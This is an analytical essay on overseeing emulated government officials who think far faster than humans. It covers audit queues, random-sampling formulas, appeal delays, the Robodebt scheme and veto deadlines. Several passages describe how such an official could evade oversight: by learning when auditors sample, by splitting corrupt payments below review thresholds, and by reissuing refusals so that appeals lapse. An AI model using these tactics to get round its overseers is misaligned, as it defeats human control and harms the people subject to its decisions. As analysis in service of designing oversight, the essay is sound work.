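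Applied to officials, Hanson's reply suggests that their ability to adapt depends on the kind of change. An emulated tax official could probably keep learning new tax rates for centuries, but might have great difficulty if parliament replaced income tax with something based on a different principle. A commenter on the post also suggests that older scientists resist new theories because their memory and health decline, and because they have much to lose by giving up a theory they spent so long learning. An emulation could avoid the decline if its model left out the ageing of the brain, but after 200 years of experience with income tax it would have even more to lose.

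Sandberg worries more that a mind will change too much than that it will stop changing. He proposes that people, software and organisations have a "change budget", the amount of change they can undergo and still be the same in the ways that matter.

The amount of change determines how much of the budget is used, however long the change takes, though people accept gradual change more easily than sudden change. Sandberg expects faster information processing to use the budget up faster. An emulated official and its voters would also disagree about what counts as gradual. If the official's views on policing reversed over 40 subjective years, it would remember a slow and reasonable change of mind, but at *s* = 100 the voters would see the reversal happen in under five months.

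### Evidence from long human lives

Psychologists have measured how much people change, although over much shorter periods. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) combined eight long-running surveys of 166,971 people in four countries to track five broad traits between the ages of 15 and 90. The average level of each trait moved by about 0.02 standard deviations a year, a unit based on how much people differ from one another. The rises and falls in conscientiousness added up to 1.91 standard deviations over the 75 years, but it ended only 0.48 higher than it began.

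The data don't support extending these rates to the 400 years an official would experience in a term at *s* = 100. That is more than five times the range of the data, and the trend might stop or reverse. Extraversion fell by 0.78 standard deviations over the 75 years, and at the same rate an official would lose 4.2 in a term, ending up less outgoing than all but about one person in 75,000. Averages also don't show how individuals change, since a trait can stay level in a population while it rises in half the people and falls in the other half.

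Studies that follow the same individuals give a better idea of whether someone will still be recognisable. Harris, Brett and colleagues (2016), in *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years*, used Scottish teachers' ratings of 1,208 pupils from about 1950, covering six characteristics such as perseverance and conscientiousness. In 2013, 174 of those pupils rated themselves and asked someone who knew them well to rate them too. Simple correlations between the early and late ratings showed no significant stability in any of the six characteristics. A model that allowed for differences between raters found significant stability in only one, "stability of moods". The sample was small, and a teacher and a spouse may mean different things by "conscientious".

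Fourteen-year-olds also have a lot of growing up to do, whereas voters would choose adults. Harris and colleagues cite an earlier study of men who took a personality test in 1947 and again thirty years later, at an average age of 77. The correlations between their earlier and later scores on the test's 13 scales ranged from 0.28 to 0.74, where 1 would mean that the men had kept the same order. Adults therefore keep a good deal of their character over thirty years, but not all of it. An official at *s* = 100 would live through those thirty years in 110 days.

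No evidence covers personality change beyond a normal lifespan, and the existing evidence doesn't show which direction it would take. *Four types of change and self‐other agreement on change in personality traits* reports that earlier research found people's positions relative to one another on personality traits growing steadier until late adulthood, then less steady in old age. If failing health causes the late decline, an emulation without an ageing body might go on becoming more settled, which would support Hanson's worry about rigidity. If the cause is something else, the emulation might drift. The people in these studies also had families, colleagues and news that moved at the same speed as they did, whereas an official at *s* = 100 would receive one year of news per subjective century.

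Voters also care about more than personality, and judges provide some evidence about the rest. *Ideological Drift Among Supreme Court Justices* (Epstein, Martin and colleagues, 2007) examined votes on the US Supreme Court from 1937 to 2005. Virtually every justice moved to the left or the right, and some changed direction several times. Presidents could be fairly sure how their appointees would vote at first, but most justices had shifted within ten years of joining the Court. An official at *s* = 100 experiences ten years in 37 days. Harry Blackmun, the best-known example, insisted that the Court had moved and he hadn't. It is hard to separate a judge's change of mind from changes in the cases and the country, but this would be easier for a fast official, because the country changes little in 37 days.

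The company an official keeps may influence which way it drifts. A study in *Actors in the Judicial Process* compared Republican-nominated justices who had links to the Federalist Society, a conservative legal network, with those who had none. Justices without links tended to drift left, as Epstein and colleagues had found, while those with links drifted right. The study connects this to group polarisation, in which like-minded people become more extreme as they talk to each other. The two groups may also have differed before they joined the Court. An official whose only quick conversations were with copies of itself would have very like-minded company.

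### Which clock a term should run on

When officials and voters live at the same speed, a four-year term of office serves several purposes at once. It gives a policy time to produce results that voters can judge, and it lets voters change their minds. Both depend on calendar time, since schools and roads improve no faster under a fast official. A term also limits how long one person can grow used to power before somebody considers replacing them, and this limit depends at least partly on the official's subjective time.

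If a four-year term ran only on the official's clock, it would last about two weeks at *s* = 100, and voters would return to the polls before the first policy had taken effect. If it ran only on the calendar, the same official could drift for 400 subjective years. A law could instead end the term after four calendar years or a set number of subjective years, whichever came first. With a limit of 40 subjective years, an official that averaged *s* = 10 would serve the full four years, and one at *s* = 100 would leave office after about five months. The number would be hard to justify from existing evidence, although human careers of 40 years have at least been observed.

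Emulation also offers a remedy that is impossible with human officials. *The Age of Em* imagines owners returning a troubled emulation to a version saved before the trouble began. If an official had gradually changed for the worse in office, a city could likewise restore the copy it saved on election day. The restored official would be the person the voters chose, but would not remember anything its predecessor had learned or promised in office.

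The saved copy might be more useful as a witness. Hanson suggests that archived copies could help courts establish what an emulation knew and intended. Overseers could wake the election-day copy once a year, give it the files on a few difficult cases and ask how it would decide them. If the serving official had decided them differently, it might have drifted or it might have learned something. The overseers would have to read the official's reasons to find out which.

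## Review: checking decisions made faster than people can read them

Overseers can read an official's reasons only at human speed. Suppose an emulated official running at *s* = 100 writes one 500-word page of decisions an hour for eight hours of each subjective day, or 800 pages in a calendar day. An auditor who reads 240 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 230 of them, leaving about 570 unread.

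### Review as a queue

The auditor's pile will grow without limit if pages arrive faster than she can read them. If she reads them in order, she will reach the pages from day 100 on day 347, by which time the official will have lived another 68 years. If she skips pages to stay up to date, she will read only 29% of them.

The number of auditors an office needs depends on how long a page takes to check:

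auditors needed = *r* × *s*

Here *r* is the time it takes to check a page divided by the time it takes to write it. The table gives the number of auditors for an official who writes a page an hour. Reading a page takes about two minutes, so one auditor who only reads could keep up with this official at *s* = 29. Checking takes longer because she also has to open the file and look up the rule.

| Time to check a page | *s* = 5 | *s* = 100 | *s* = 1,000 |
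|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes (reading only) | 0.2 | 3.5 | 35 |
| 10 minutes | 0.8 | 17 | 167 |
| 1 hour | 5 | 100 | 1,000 |

These figures assume that auditors work seven days a week, as an emulated official could. With a five-day week, the office would need 40% more auditors.

A review office would also need some spare capacity. In the simplest standard model of a queue, files arrive at random and take varying times to check. If a reviewer can check an average of *μ* files a day and an average of *λ* arrive, the average time from a file's arrival to the end of its check is 1/(*μ* − *λ*) days. For a reviewer who can check ten files a day, that is half a day when eight arrive daily and ten days when 9.9 arrive.

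The consequences of a backlog depend on when decisions take effect. If no decision takes effect until an auditor has read it, the auditors' reading speed limits the official's output, and an official with one auditor can achieve no more than it would at *s* = 29. If decisions take effect at once, the official keeps its speed, but people live under decisions that no overseer has read.

### More auditors, summaries and random checks

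A government could hire more auditors, but it would have to find people with the right skills. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* (2026) reports that the US House's Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers draft and check bills, has 59% more attorneys than in the 116th Congress, which began in 2019. It also reports that their average experience has fallen by 22%. Dividing the work among auditors also hides patterns. If a planning official favours one builder in eight permits and four auditors share the files equally, each might see only two of the eight.

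Summaries save more time. With one page of summary for every twenty pages of the original, the auditor could read a day's summaries in under an hour and a half and use the rest of the day to compare 24% of the originals with their summaries. But she would depend on whoever decided what to leave out, and an official could omit a weak reason without writing anything false.

Software can summarise some things more safely than others. The House lawyers use a program called the Comparative Print Suite, which shows how a bill would change existing law and returns an error when it cannot place a change with confidence. The question is narrow, and a lawyer can check the answer against the text. It is much harder to summarise whether a refusal was fair.

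Random checks avoid relying on anyone's choice of what matters. If an auditor checks a share *f* of decisions, she has a 1 − *f* chance of missing any particular violation. If there are *k* violations, her chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

At *f* = 5% and *k* = 20, that is 64%.

| Share checked (*f*) | 1 violation | 5 violations | 20 violations | 100 violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
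| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every violation in the decisions she reads and that the official cannot predict which decisions she will choose. At *s* = 100, an official has 100 subjective days between daily samples, long enough to notice a habit such as avoiding lengthy files. The sample should therefore be drawn by lottery, and only after the official has committed to its decisions.

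Random checks can still expose a bad habit when an official works faster, but they miss more individual violations. Suppose that 1% of pages contain a violation and the auditor reads 230 random pages a day. She has about a 90% chance of finding at least one violation whether the official writes 800 pages a day (*s* = 100) or 8,000 (*s* = 1,000). But she would miss about six violations a day at the lower speed and about 78 at the higher one, and her chance of catching a single grave violation would fall from 29% to 3%.

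### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two kinds of oversight, "police patrols" and "fire alarms". Random checks are an example of police patrols, in which overseers look for problems themselves. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare list other examples, including reading documents, commissioning studies, visiting sites and holding hearings. Overseers who rely on fire alarms set up a system that lets citizens and interest groups watch an agency for them, then wait for complaints.

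McCubbins, Noll and Weingast explain the appeal of fire alarms in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989). Patrols take up the time of politicians and their staff. If the people a law is meant to benefit can easily detect and report an agency's failures, politicians can save their time for the reported cases.

Fire alarms also suit a fast official better than patrols do in one respect. As the official makes more decisions, a patrol has more to check, but there are also more people who might raise an alarm. If the official decides 400 planning applications a day, each of the 400 applicants has one letter to read and knows her own case better than an auditor would.

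However, most people who receive a bad decision don't complain. PBS News Hour reported that American health insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021, according to federal data, and customers appealed only about 0.2% of them. At that rate, 400 planning decisions a day would produce fewer than one complaint. At 5% they would produce twenty, and if each took half a day to investigate, the city would need ten investigators to prevent a backlog.

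Complaints also arrive late. If the first one takes two weeks, the official will have made 5,600 decisions by then and lived almost four subjective years, perhaps repeating the same mistake. Some harms prompt no complaints at all, because each person is harmed only slightly or because nobody knows the cause. The law professor Bridget Dooling describes an example in an abstract reproduced by Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). US agencies use AI to write regulations but do not acknowledge it in specific cases, and the text can pass undetected, so people who might challenge a rule on those grounds lack the information to do so.

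An alarm also works only if the official expects overseers to undo its decision or punish it, and that expectation is harder to create when punishment comes many subjective years later. Even perfect monitoring might not be enough. McCubbins and colleagues show that once an agency departs from the policy legislators agreed on, some legislators may prefer the new policy and refuse to restore the old one.

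How much this matters depends partly on how officials behave when they know more than their overseers. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, describe a dispute between scholars who assume that expert bureaucrats will systematically mislead legislators and scholars who assume that oversight is enough to prevent it. An official that gains a century of experience each calendar year would know far more than its overseers, so a city would have more reason to worry if the first group were right.

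### Approving decisions in seconds

Some laws require a person to approve each decision, but approval can become a formality. Many US states require an insurer's doctors to review a claim before the company rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the health insurer Cigna used an algorithm to flag claims for tests and treatments that were not on its accepted list for the patient's diagnosis. Former employees said that doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

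According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours altogether. One doctor denied 121,000 claims, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average pace. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was designed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was incorrect to say doctors could reject claims without examining them.

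The investigation is good evidence that an organisation can have people sign off on decisions without judging them. It is weaker evidence that speed alone causes this, because Cigna had a financial reason to make denials cheap. The former executive who developed the system said that reviewing each denial by hand would mean hiring many more doctors. The records don't show how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong.

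Cigna's doctors also faced time pressure in other cases. A later ProPublica article, reposted by PNHP, a physicians' group that campaigns for national health insurance, reported that the company's dashboards listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance. Some doctors complained to a colleague that they couldn't do a good job in that time.

A reviewer who has the file and the time to read it can still miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it. If one in 200 of an emulated official's decisions were wrong, an auditor who approved everything would be right 99.5% of the time and would rarely learn about her mistakes. She would also have more reason to trust the official than to trust most software, because it copies someone voters chose for good judgement.

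An audit office could measure this effect by adding known errors to some of the files. If an auditor found ten of twenty such errors, the office should halve *f* in the formula for random checks. A 5% sample would then have a 40% chance of exposing at least one of twenty violations, instead of 64%.

### Drafting laws and rules with language models

Language models let people produce text roughly as fast as a fast official would, so offices that use them provide some evidence of how reviewers cope. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. The department's general counsel said a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. He wanted staff to go from an idea to a complete draft ready for White House review in 30 days. Complex regulations can otherwise take months or years.

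One employee concluded from a demonstration that the staff's job would be to proofread. The department had meanwhile lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys. If a lawyer needed two working days to check a draft that took 20 minutes to produce, checking would take 48 times as long as drafting (*r* = 48), and one person drafting all day could keep 48 lawyers busy.

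The plan shows how an agency might let its output exceed what it can review, but not what happens when an agency does this. When ProPublica published its article, it could identify only one rule drafted with AI, an unpublished aviation rule. Two technology officials in the administration doubted the department's claim to be leading a wider effort, and one called it marketing.

The Treasury also has an AI tool that picks regulations to rescind and drafts regulatory documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative model to analyse public comments. Public comment is one of the ways outsiders review a proposed rule, so software can now be involved in both writing a rule and reading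 the objections to it. Former federal officials warn that courts may overturn rules made with such tools.

The House Office of Legislative Counsel offers better evidence about the reviewers themselves. The Next Web reports that a person who has advised the office told Politico that its lawyers take longer to fix AI-drafted bills than to write them from scratch. If so, *r* is greater than 1, and one reviewer could not keep up with one author even at *s* = 1. The errors are small but important, such as a definition of "state" that leaves out Washington DC.

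Most of the extra work seems to come from the quality of the drafts rather than their number. Politico cited a 72% rise in requests to the office, but that covered only the first 60 days of the current Congress, and the rise over 13 months was 5.7%. The claim about review time comes from an anonymous source, although the head of the office also testified that outside text, whether written by people or computers, often takes significantly longer to review.

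An emulated official would probably make fewer of these mistakes, and it could explain what it meant. That is an advantage over some congressional staff, who reportedly know their own bills less well when AI drafts them (Engadget, *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*). But the official's memory would fade too, because at *s* = 100 a month-old decision would be more than eight subjective years in its past.

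### Reviewing kinds of decision

Overseers could avoid much of the queue by reviewing kinds of decisions instead of every decision. An auditor can judge whether a parking rule is fair without reading all 10,000 fines issued under it. Their work would then grow with the number of rules, however fast officials applied them.

In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to its list for automatic denials. It estimated in an internal presentation that the change would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million. An outside reviewer who saw the presentation could have questioned all those denials at once, before Cigna made any of them.

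The same investigation gives an example of what such a reviewer would miss. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that confirmed a patient's vitamin D deficiency. After he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient had no earlier record of a deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read the medical record and found the test justified. The patient had bone pain, but a reviewer would have to open his file to learn that. Someone who looked only at a rule against testing people without symptoms might find it reasonable.

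An auditor could combine both approaches by reading every decision of the most important kinds and sampling the rest. Suppose 20 of the official's 400 daily decisions each spend more than $100,000, and the auditor gives each of them 15 minutes. That takes five hours, and in the remaining three she can read about 11% of the other decisions. She will see any corrupt payment above $100,000, whereas a random sample of all the decisions would have given her a 29% chance of seeing it.

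But an official who knows the limit could split a corrupt payment of $500,000 into ten payments of $50,000. The auditor would have about a 70% chance of reading at least one, but it would look like an ordinary payment. Human officials can do this too, but a fast one has more time to study the limits and plan around them. Software that added up payments by recipient would expose the simplest version of this.

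Legislators can also control officials through procedure. McCubbins and colleagues argue that legislators need to constrain how an agency makes decisions because they may be unable to correct it afterwards. For example, in 1977 Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency to keep a more elaborate written record of its rulemaking and explain its reasons more clearly. Such paperwork slows a human agency down, but an official at *s* = 100 could write hundreds of pages of reasons overnight, so the extra work would fall mainly on the people reading them.

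Review by kind works best when the official applies settled rules, but voters would choose an emulated official partly for its judgement in cases no rule covers. If it adopted one new policy each subjective month, auditors would receive more than three a day at *s* = 100. The auditors could limit the number of new policies, but the official would then have to keep applying rules it already thought were wrong while it waited for them to review the replacements.

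## Appeal: contesting decisions that have already taken effect

Auditors will miss some bad decisions, but the people affected can still appeal. The homeowner whose extension an emulated official refused receives notice of the refusal, finds help, files her case, attends a hearing, waits for the judgment and, if she wins, gets a remedy. A fast official can shorten its own part of each step, but the rest depends on how quickly she, her lawyer and the judges think and act.

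### The steps of an appeal

An official running at 100 times human speed could send the refusal seconds after making it. But the homeowner might be away or have moved house, and she needs time to decide whether an appeal is worth the money. A planning lawyer may have no free appointment for two weeks. The official could save her some of this time by attaching the whole file to the refusal and explaining which points an appeal board might decide differently.

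Filing takes longer, because the homeowner has to collect evidence from people who are no faster than she is, such as a surveyor or a neighbour. The official could write its reply the same afternoon.

A government could shorten the wait for a hearing date by appointing more judges. The hearing itself cannot get much shorter, because people can only talk so fast. Afterwards the judges need time to read and think, and to persuade one another if several hear the case. If the homeowner wins, the official could grant the permit within minutes, but by then her builder may have taken another job.

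### How long appeals take

In the year to September 2025, the median appeal decided on its merits in the US federal courts of appeals took 9.9 months from the notice of appeal to the final order, according to U.S. Courts' *Table B-4*. The median for appeals against federal agencies, the closest match to the homeowner's, was 13.7 months, according to *Table B-4C*. Neither figure covers the Federal Circuit, a specialist court.

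Australians can take many such disputes to a tribunal, which is cheaper and faster than a court and can replace the agency's decision with its own. The table includes the tribunal's median times between July 2023 and May 2024, taken from the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024), a study of how four agencies deal with the tribunal.

| Appeal | Median length | Subjective time at *s* = 5 | Subjective time at *s* = 100 |
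|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, welfare and child support | 16 weeks | 1.5 years | 31 years |
| Australia, disability insurance | 26 weeks | 2.5 years | 50 years |
| US, all federal appeals | 9.9 months | 4.1 years | 83 years |
| Australia, workers' compensation | 44 weeks | 4.2 years | 84 years |
| US, appeals against agencies | 13.7 months | 5.7 years | 114 years |
| Australia, visas and citizenship | 127 weeks | 12 years | 243 years |

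In the American agency cases, the two sides took a median of 6.0 months to file their written arguments. The cases then waited 6.4 months for a hearing or for the judges to take them up on paper, and judges who had heard oral argument took another 3.0 months to decide. Even with enough judges to remove the 6.4-month wait, an argued appeal would take roughly nine months, or 75 subjective years at *s* = 100. Judges who decide on paper alone take a median of 0.2 months, but those six days would still be more than a year and a half of subjective time for the official.

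The Australian visa cases show that an appeal can be mostly waiting. In eleven months the tribunal received 26,915 visa cases and finished 22,049. At the end, 59,949 were still undecided, about two and a half years' work at that rate. A fast official who refused more visas would lengthen the queue unless the tribunal also grew.

### What the official can do in the meantime

The official does not have to stop making similar decisions while the homeowner waits for her appeal. Suppose it refused her extension because of a new reading of the flood rules, and 1% of its 400 daily planning decisions use the same reading. By the end of a 13.7-month appeal it would have made about 1,700 such decisions, compared with 17 for a human official. If she wins, the city has 1,700 files to reopen, and some of those people may have sold their houses. A law could suspend the new reading until the appeal ended,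 which would prevent wrong refusals if she won but delay 1,700 correct decisions if she lost. Without such a law, winning may not be enough, because a city can find it hard to go back to an earlier policy.

The official could also withdraw the refusal and issue a slightly different one. In many systems the appeal would then lapse, since the decision it challenged no longer exists, and the homeowner would have to start again. If a new refusal takes a subjective week to draft, the official needs less than two hours of calendar time. Three rounds would take the official about five hours and delay the homeowner by almost three and a half years. Human officials can do this too, but each new refusal takes them a week. A tribunal could prevent these restarts by treating any replacement refusal as part of the same appeal.

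A fast official would also use quick replacement to correct its own mistakes. If the homeowner's letter arrives at nine in the morning and points out that the official measured from the wrong boundary, the official will have had more than two subjective weeks to check by one o'clock. It could grant the permit before she had paid a lawyer. The replacement helps her if it gives her what she asked for, but it may not help other people with the same problem, because no judge will have ruled on the mistake and they may never hear of it. The official could look for them by rechecking old refusals, and at ten subjective minutes a file it could recheck 10,000 in 17 hours. A law could require this whenever an official concedes a case.

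The official could spend the rest of the wait improving its defence. How much this matters depends on the type of appeal. Courts typically ask only whether a decision was lawful, but the Australian tribunal makes a fresh decision and can consider evidence the original official lacked. There, an official could use arguments it thought of subjective decades after the refusal, usually against someone without a lawyer. Limiting the length of submissions would help, as would requiring the official to defend its original reasons. Preparation can also benefit the appellant, because an official that studies its decision carefully may realise it cannot defend the decision and concede.

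### Robodebt

Australia has greatly sped up one kind of decision while leaving its appeals system much as it was. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, reported in July 2023 on Robodebt, a scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the inquiry's overview. Before the scheme, staff at the Department of Human Services checked about 20,000 files a year in which a person's declared earnings differed from tax records, contacting the person and, if necessary, the employer. Under Robodebt, a computer compared the records and the person had to explain any difference online. The department planned 866,857 of these reviews for the first three financial years the scheme covered, which would have taken 43 years at the old rate.

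If the person did not reply or could not disprove the figure, the program spread the employer's total evenly across the period. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 between July and December, lost her job and claimed benefits from January to June. If her employer's record covered the whole financial year, the program would record earnings of A$500 in each of the 26 fortnights and calculate that she had been overpaid in those when she earned nothing. The law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight, so the method was unlawful as well as inaccurate.

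The safeguards failed at the first step, because many people never received notice. The department sent letters to the addresses it had on file, although the debts went back years. Its staff wanted to push people online, so they left their division's telephone number out of the letters. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact. Those who did might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months.

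The Australian Government's response to the inquiry counted 681,292 reviews from early 2017. Spread evenly until the scheme ended in November 2019, that is about 4,600 a week, compared with fewer than 400 a week before. *Accountability and justice*, a report that called for the inquiry, estimated that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of these people for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors.

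Some people did appeal, and they often won. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled in March 2017 that the averaging method was unlawful, and did so four more times that year. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the inquiry found 431 cases, going back to 2016, in which the tribunal was not satisfied with debts based on averaging. The tribunal accepted such debts in another 114. A minister's answer to Parliament, in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, dates Carney's first ruling to 8 March and gives 424 adverse cases. On either count, the tribunal ruled on averaging about once for every 800 people who received a debt.

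The department neither appealed against Carney's rulings nor stopped using the method. The tribunal's first tier heard cases in private, but an appeal would have gone to the second tier, which publishes its decisions. InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) reports that when a claimant later took a test case to the Federal Court, the department recalculated her debt from her actual income instead of letting the case proceed. As a result, the court did not rule on other people's debts. The department wound the scheme back only in November 2019, after the government's most senior legal adviser told it that parts of the method were unlawful.

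Speed explains only part of this failure. Carney's first ruling came about six months after the online launch, and the scheme then ran for another 32 months because the department ignored it. An official at *s* = 100 would have experienced about 50 years before the ruling and 270 years after it. A faster tribunal could have shortened the wait for a ruling, but it could have done little about the years that followed while the department was free to ignore its rulings.

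The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the head of the department's internal reviews never read the key ruling and told the inquiry that a branch of 400 people could not read 13,000 tribunal decisions a year. That is about 33 decisions per person, on top of their other work. A fast official could not use this excuse, because at *s* = 100 it could spend ten minutes of its own time on each decision and read all 13,000 in less than a day. But officials can read a ruling and still not follow it. In August 2024 the tribunal cast doubt on the way the Department of Social Services recalculated other debts. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the department announced that October that it would follow its own interpretation of the law instead.

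The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends that staff stop recovering a debt while someone disputes it, unless the law expressly allows them to continue. It also recommends that senior officials see significant tribunal rulings and that the tribunal publish them. Publication matters more as decisions speed up, because thousands of people who received the same kind of letter can learn from one person's successful appeal that theirs may also be wrong.

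The remedy took longest. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* reports that the government settled a class action in 2020, agreeing to repay more than A$720 million, drop A$400 million in demands and pay A$112 million in compensation. Lawyers reopened the case after the inquiry uncovered new evidence, and in June 2026 a judge approved another A$475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each. The scheme has now cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The budget package that introduced it was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Caulfield (2026), in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, reports that the company that funded the class action is appealing its payout from the settlement.

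### Punishment that arrives late

Appeals can also make officials more careful, but less so if the punishment is many subjective years away. Economists often model this by assuming that a future event loses a fixed share of its weight each year. If the official discounts by its own clock, a punishment keeps this share of its weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + *r*)^(*s* × *T*)

Here *T* is the delay in calendar years and *r* is the discount rate per subjective year. The table uses *r* = 3%.

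| Calendar delay | *s* = 1 | *s* = 5 | *s* = 30 | *s* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 99% | 93% | 64% | 23% |
| 13.7 months | 97% | 84% | 36% | 3% |
| 9 years | 77% | 26% | 0.03% | almost 0 |

For an official at *s* = 100, a punishment six months away is 50 subjective years away, and it would have to be more than four times as severe to have the same effect as an immediate one. Misconduct can realistically take nine years to be established. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found, in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct over Robodebt. One had misled other officials in 2015 while they prepared the proposal for Cabinet, and the other had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission did not refer either of them for prosecution, because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence.

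The 3% rate is an assumption, and psychologists often find that people discount the distant future less steeply than a constant rate implies. Under one common alternative, 1/(1 + *r* × *s* × *T*), the punishment keeps 40% of its weight after 50 subjective years instead of 23%. Nobody knows which formula would fit someone who expects to live for centuries.

The effect of a delayed punishment also depends on its type. Interest accrues in calendar time, so at 3% a year an official who expects a fine of A$10,000 in six months has to set aside about A$9,850 now. The delayed fine therefore costs nearly as much as an immediate one, although an impatient official might still spend the money. Losing office after six months is a weaker threat, because the official can enjoy 50 subjective years of power first.

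A city could prevent the discount by pausing the official as soon as a serious case opened, since a paused emulation does not experience the wait. But the city would then lose its official for months over an accusation that might be false, and opponents could use accusations to get rid of officials they disliked.

Discounting may also matter much less to an official who cares about its reputation. A human who retires before a scandal breaks may escape most of the disgrace, whereas an emulation that does not age might have to live with it for centuries. It would also spend the 50 years before the judgment knowing what it had done and hiding it from colleagues. But the effect depends on whose opinion the official values. The Royal Commission was dismayed by how far public servants would go to please ministers who wanted savings.

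An official with a sense of duty may not consider the punishment at all. Someone who refuses bribes because they are wrong has the same reason to refuse whether a trial is six months or six centuries away. But 50 subjective years can change an official's character, and that motive may not survive. A dutiful official can also make an honest mistake, so the homeowner would still need her appeal.

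## Veto: blocking decisions within a fixed time

An appeal begins after an official has made a decision, but a veto lets an overseer stop the decision outright. Under a deadline veto, the decision stands unless she rejects it in time, while under a consent rule it has no effect until she agrees to it. An official's speed weakens deadline vetoes much more than consent rules. The evidence comes from vetoes that humans use on one another and from a mathematical model of an overseer who can only reject.

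### Silence as approval or refusal

Suppose an emulated official proposes one new rule each subjective month, and a mayor has 60 days to veto each proposal. The mayor needs six days to study a proposal properly, so she can study ten in 60 days.

| Speed factor | Rules proposed in 60 days | Rules the mayor cannot study |
|---|---|---|
| *s* = 1 | 2 | 0 |
| *s* = 5 | 10 | 0 |
| *s* = 30 | 60 | 50 |
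| *s* = 100 | 200 | 190 |

The 190 unstudied rules take effect under a deadline veto, but under a consent rule they wait for the overseer's approval and the city stays as it was. In general, an official running *s* times as fast as a human makes *s* × *n* proposals in the window, where *n* is the number it would make at human speed. If the overseer can study *m* of them, *s* × *n* − *m* go unstudied, or none if she can study them all.

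Speed weakens a consent rule too, though less. The official has more than 16 subjective years in those 60 days to prepare arguments to persuade the mayor. A backlog of 190 rules, some of them useful, would also tempt her to sign without reading, as Cigna's doctors did. But if she is ill, on holiday or overwhelmed, her silence only delays the rules.

### Four veto windows

The table gives the terms of four existing vetoes and how much time an official at *s* = 100 would experience during each. A delegated act is a detailed rule that the European Commission makes under a power granted by an EU law.

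| Veto | Window | Subjective length at *s* = 100 | If the overseer does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US President, over a bill | 10 days, not counting Sundays | About 3 years | The bill becomes law, unless Congress's adjournment prevents its return |
| US Congress, over an agency's rule (Congressional Review Act) | 60 days to introduce a resolution | At least 16 years | The rule stands |
| US Congress, over military action (War Powers Resolution) | 60 days, plus up to 30 to withdraw | 16 to 25 years | The President must end the action |
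| European Parliament or Council, over a delegated act | Usually two months | About 17 years | The act takes effect |

The President has ten days, not counting Sundays, to veto a bill, which comes to 11 or 12 calendar days. If Congress adjourns during that time and he cannot return the bill, it fails unless he signs it. The same power can therefore work as a deadline veto or a consent rule, depending on the date.

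The Congressional Review Act gives members of Congress 60 days after Congress receives a rule to introduce a resolution disapproving it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* (2018), the 60 days include weekends and holidays but exclude days when either chamber is away for more than three days. *Congressional Review of Agency Rulemaking*, a guide from ACUS, a federal agency that studies administrative procedure, explains that Congress can then vote on the resolution at any time before that Congress ends.

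Rules that arrive late in a session get a second period of review the next year. The Congressional Research Service's *August 19, 2025, Is Estimated to Be the Beginning* calculated that rules submitted from that date would probably remain open to new resolutions until late March 2026. For an official at *s* = 100, that deadline is about 60 subjective years after submission.

In the EU, the Parliament needs a majority of all its members to block a delegated act, so staying away has the same effect as voting for the act. The window for objecting can also be longer than two months. Denys, in *Several ECR MEPs reject delegated act on low carbon hydrogen*, reports an extension that gave the full Parliament time to vote on an objection.

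The War Powers Resolution works as a consent rule with a trial period. The President must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and must withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress has authorised the action. He can take 30 more days, but only to withdraw the forces safely, according to CBS News' *As Iran war nears key 60-day deadline, Congress and Trump face choices*.

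The law's meaning was disputed in 2026, during the war with Iran. President Trump notified Congress on 2 March, so most members expected the deadline to fall on 1 May. KIOS's *Republicans say they will defer to Trump on Iran war* (2026) reports that the Senate rejected a sixth attempt to halt the war and Congress then left for a week. On the day of the deadline, the President wrote that hostilities had "terminated" because there had been no exchange of fire since 7 April. Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat, replied that the naval blockade of Iran was still war (both quoted in Fox News' *Congress ignores key deadline as Republicans ready 'restraint' on Trump's war*, 2026).

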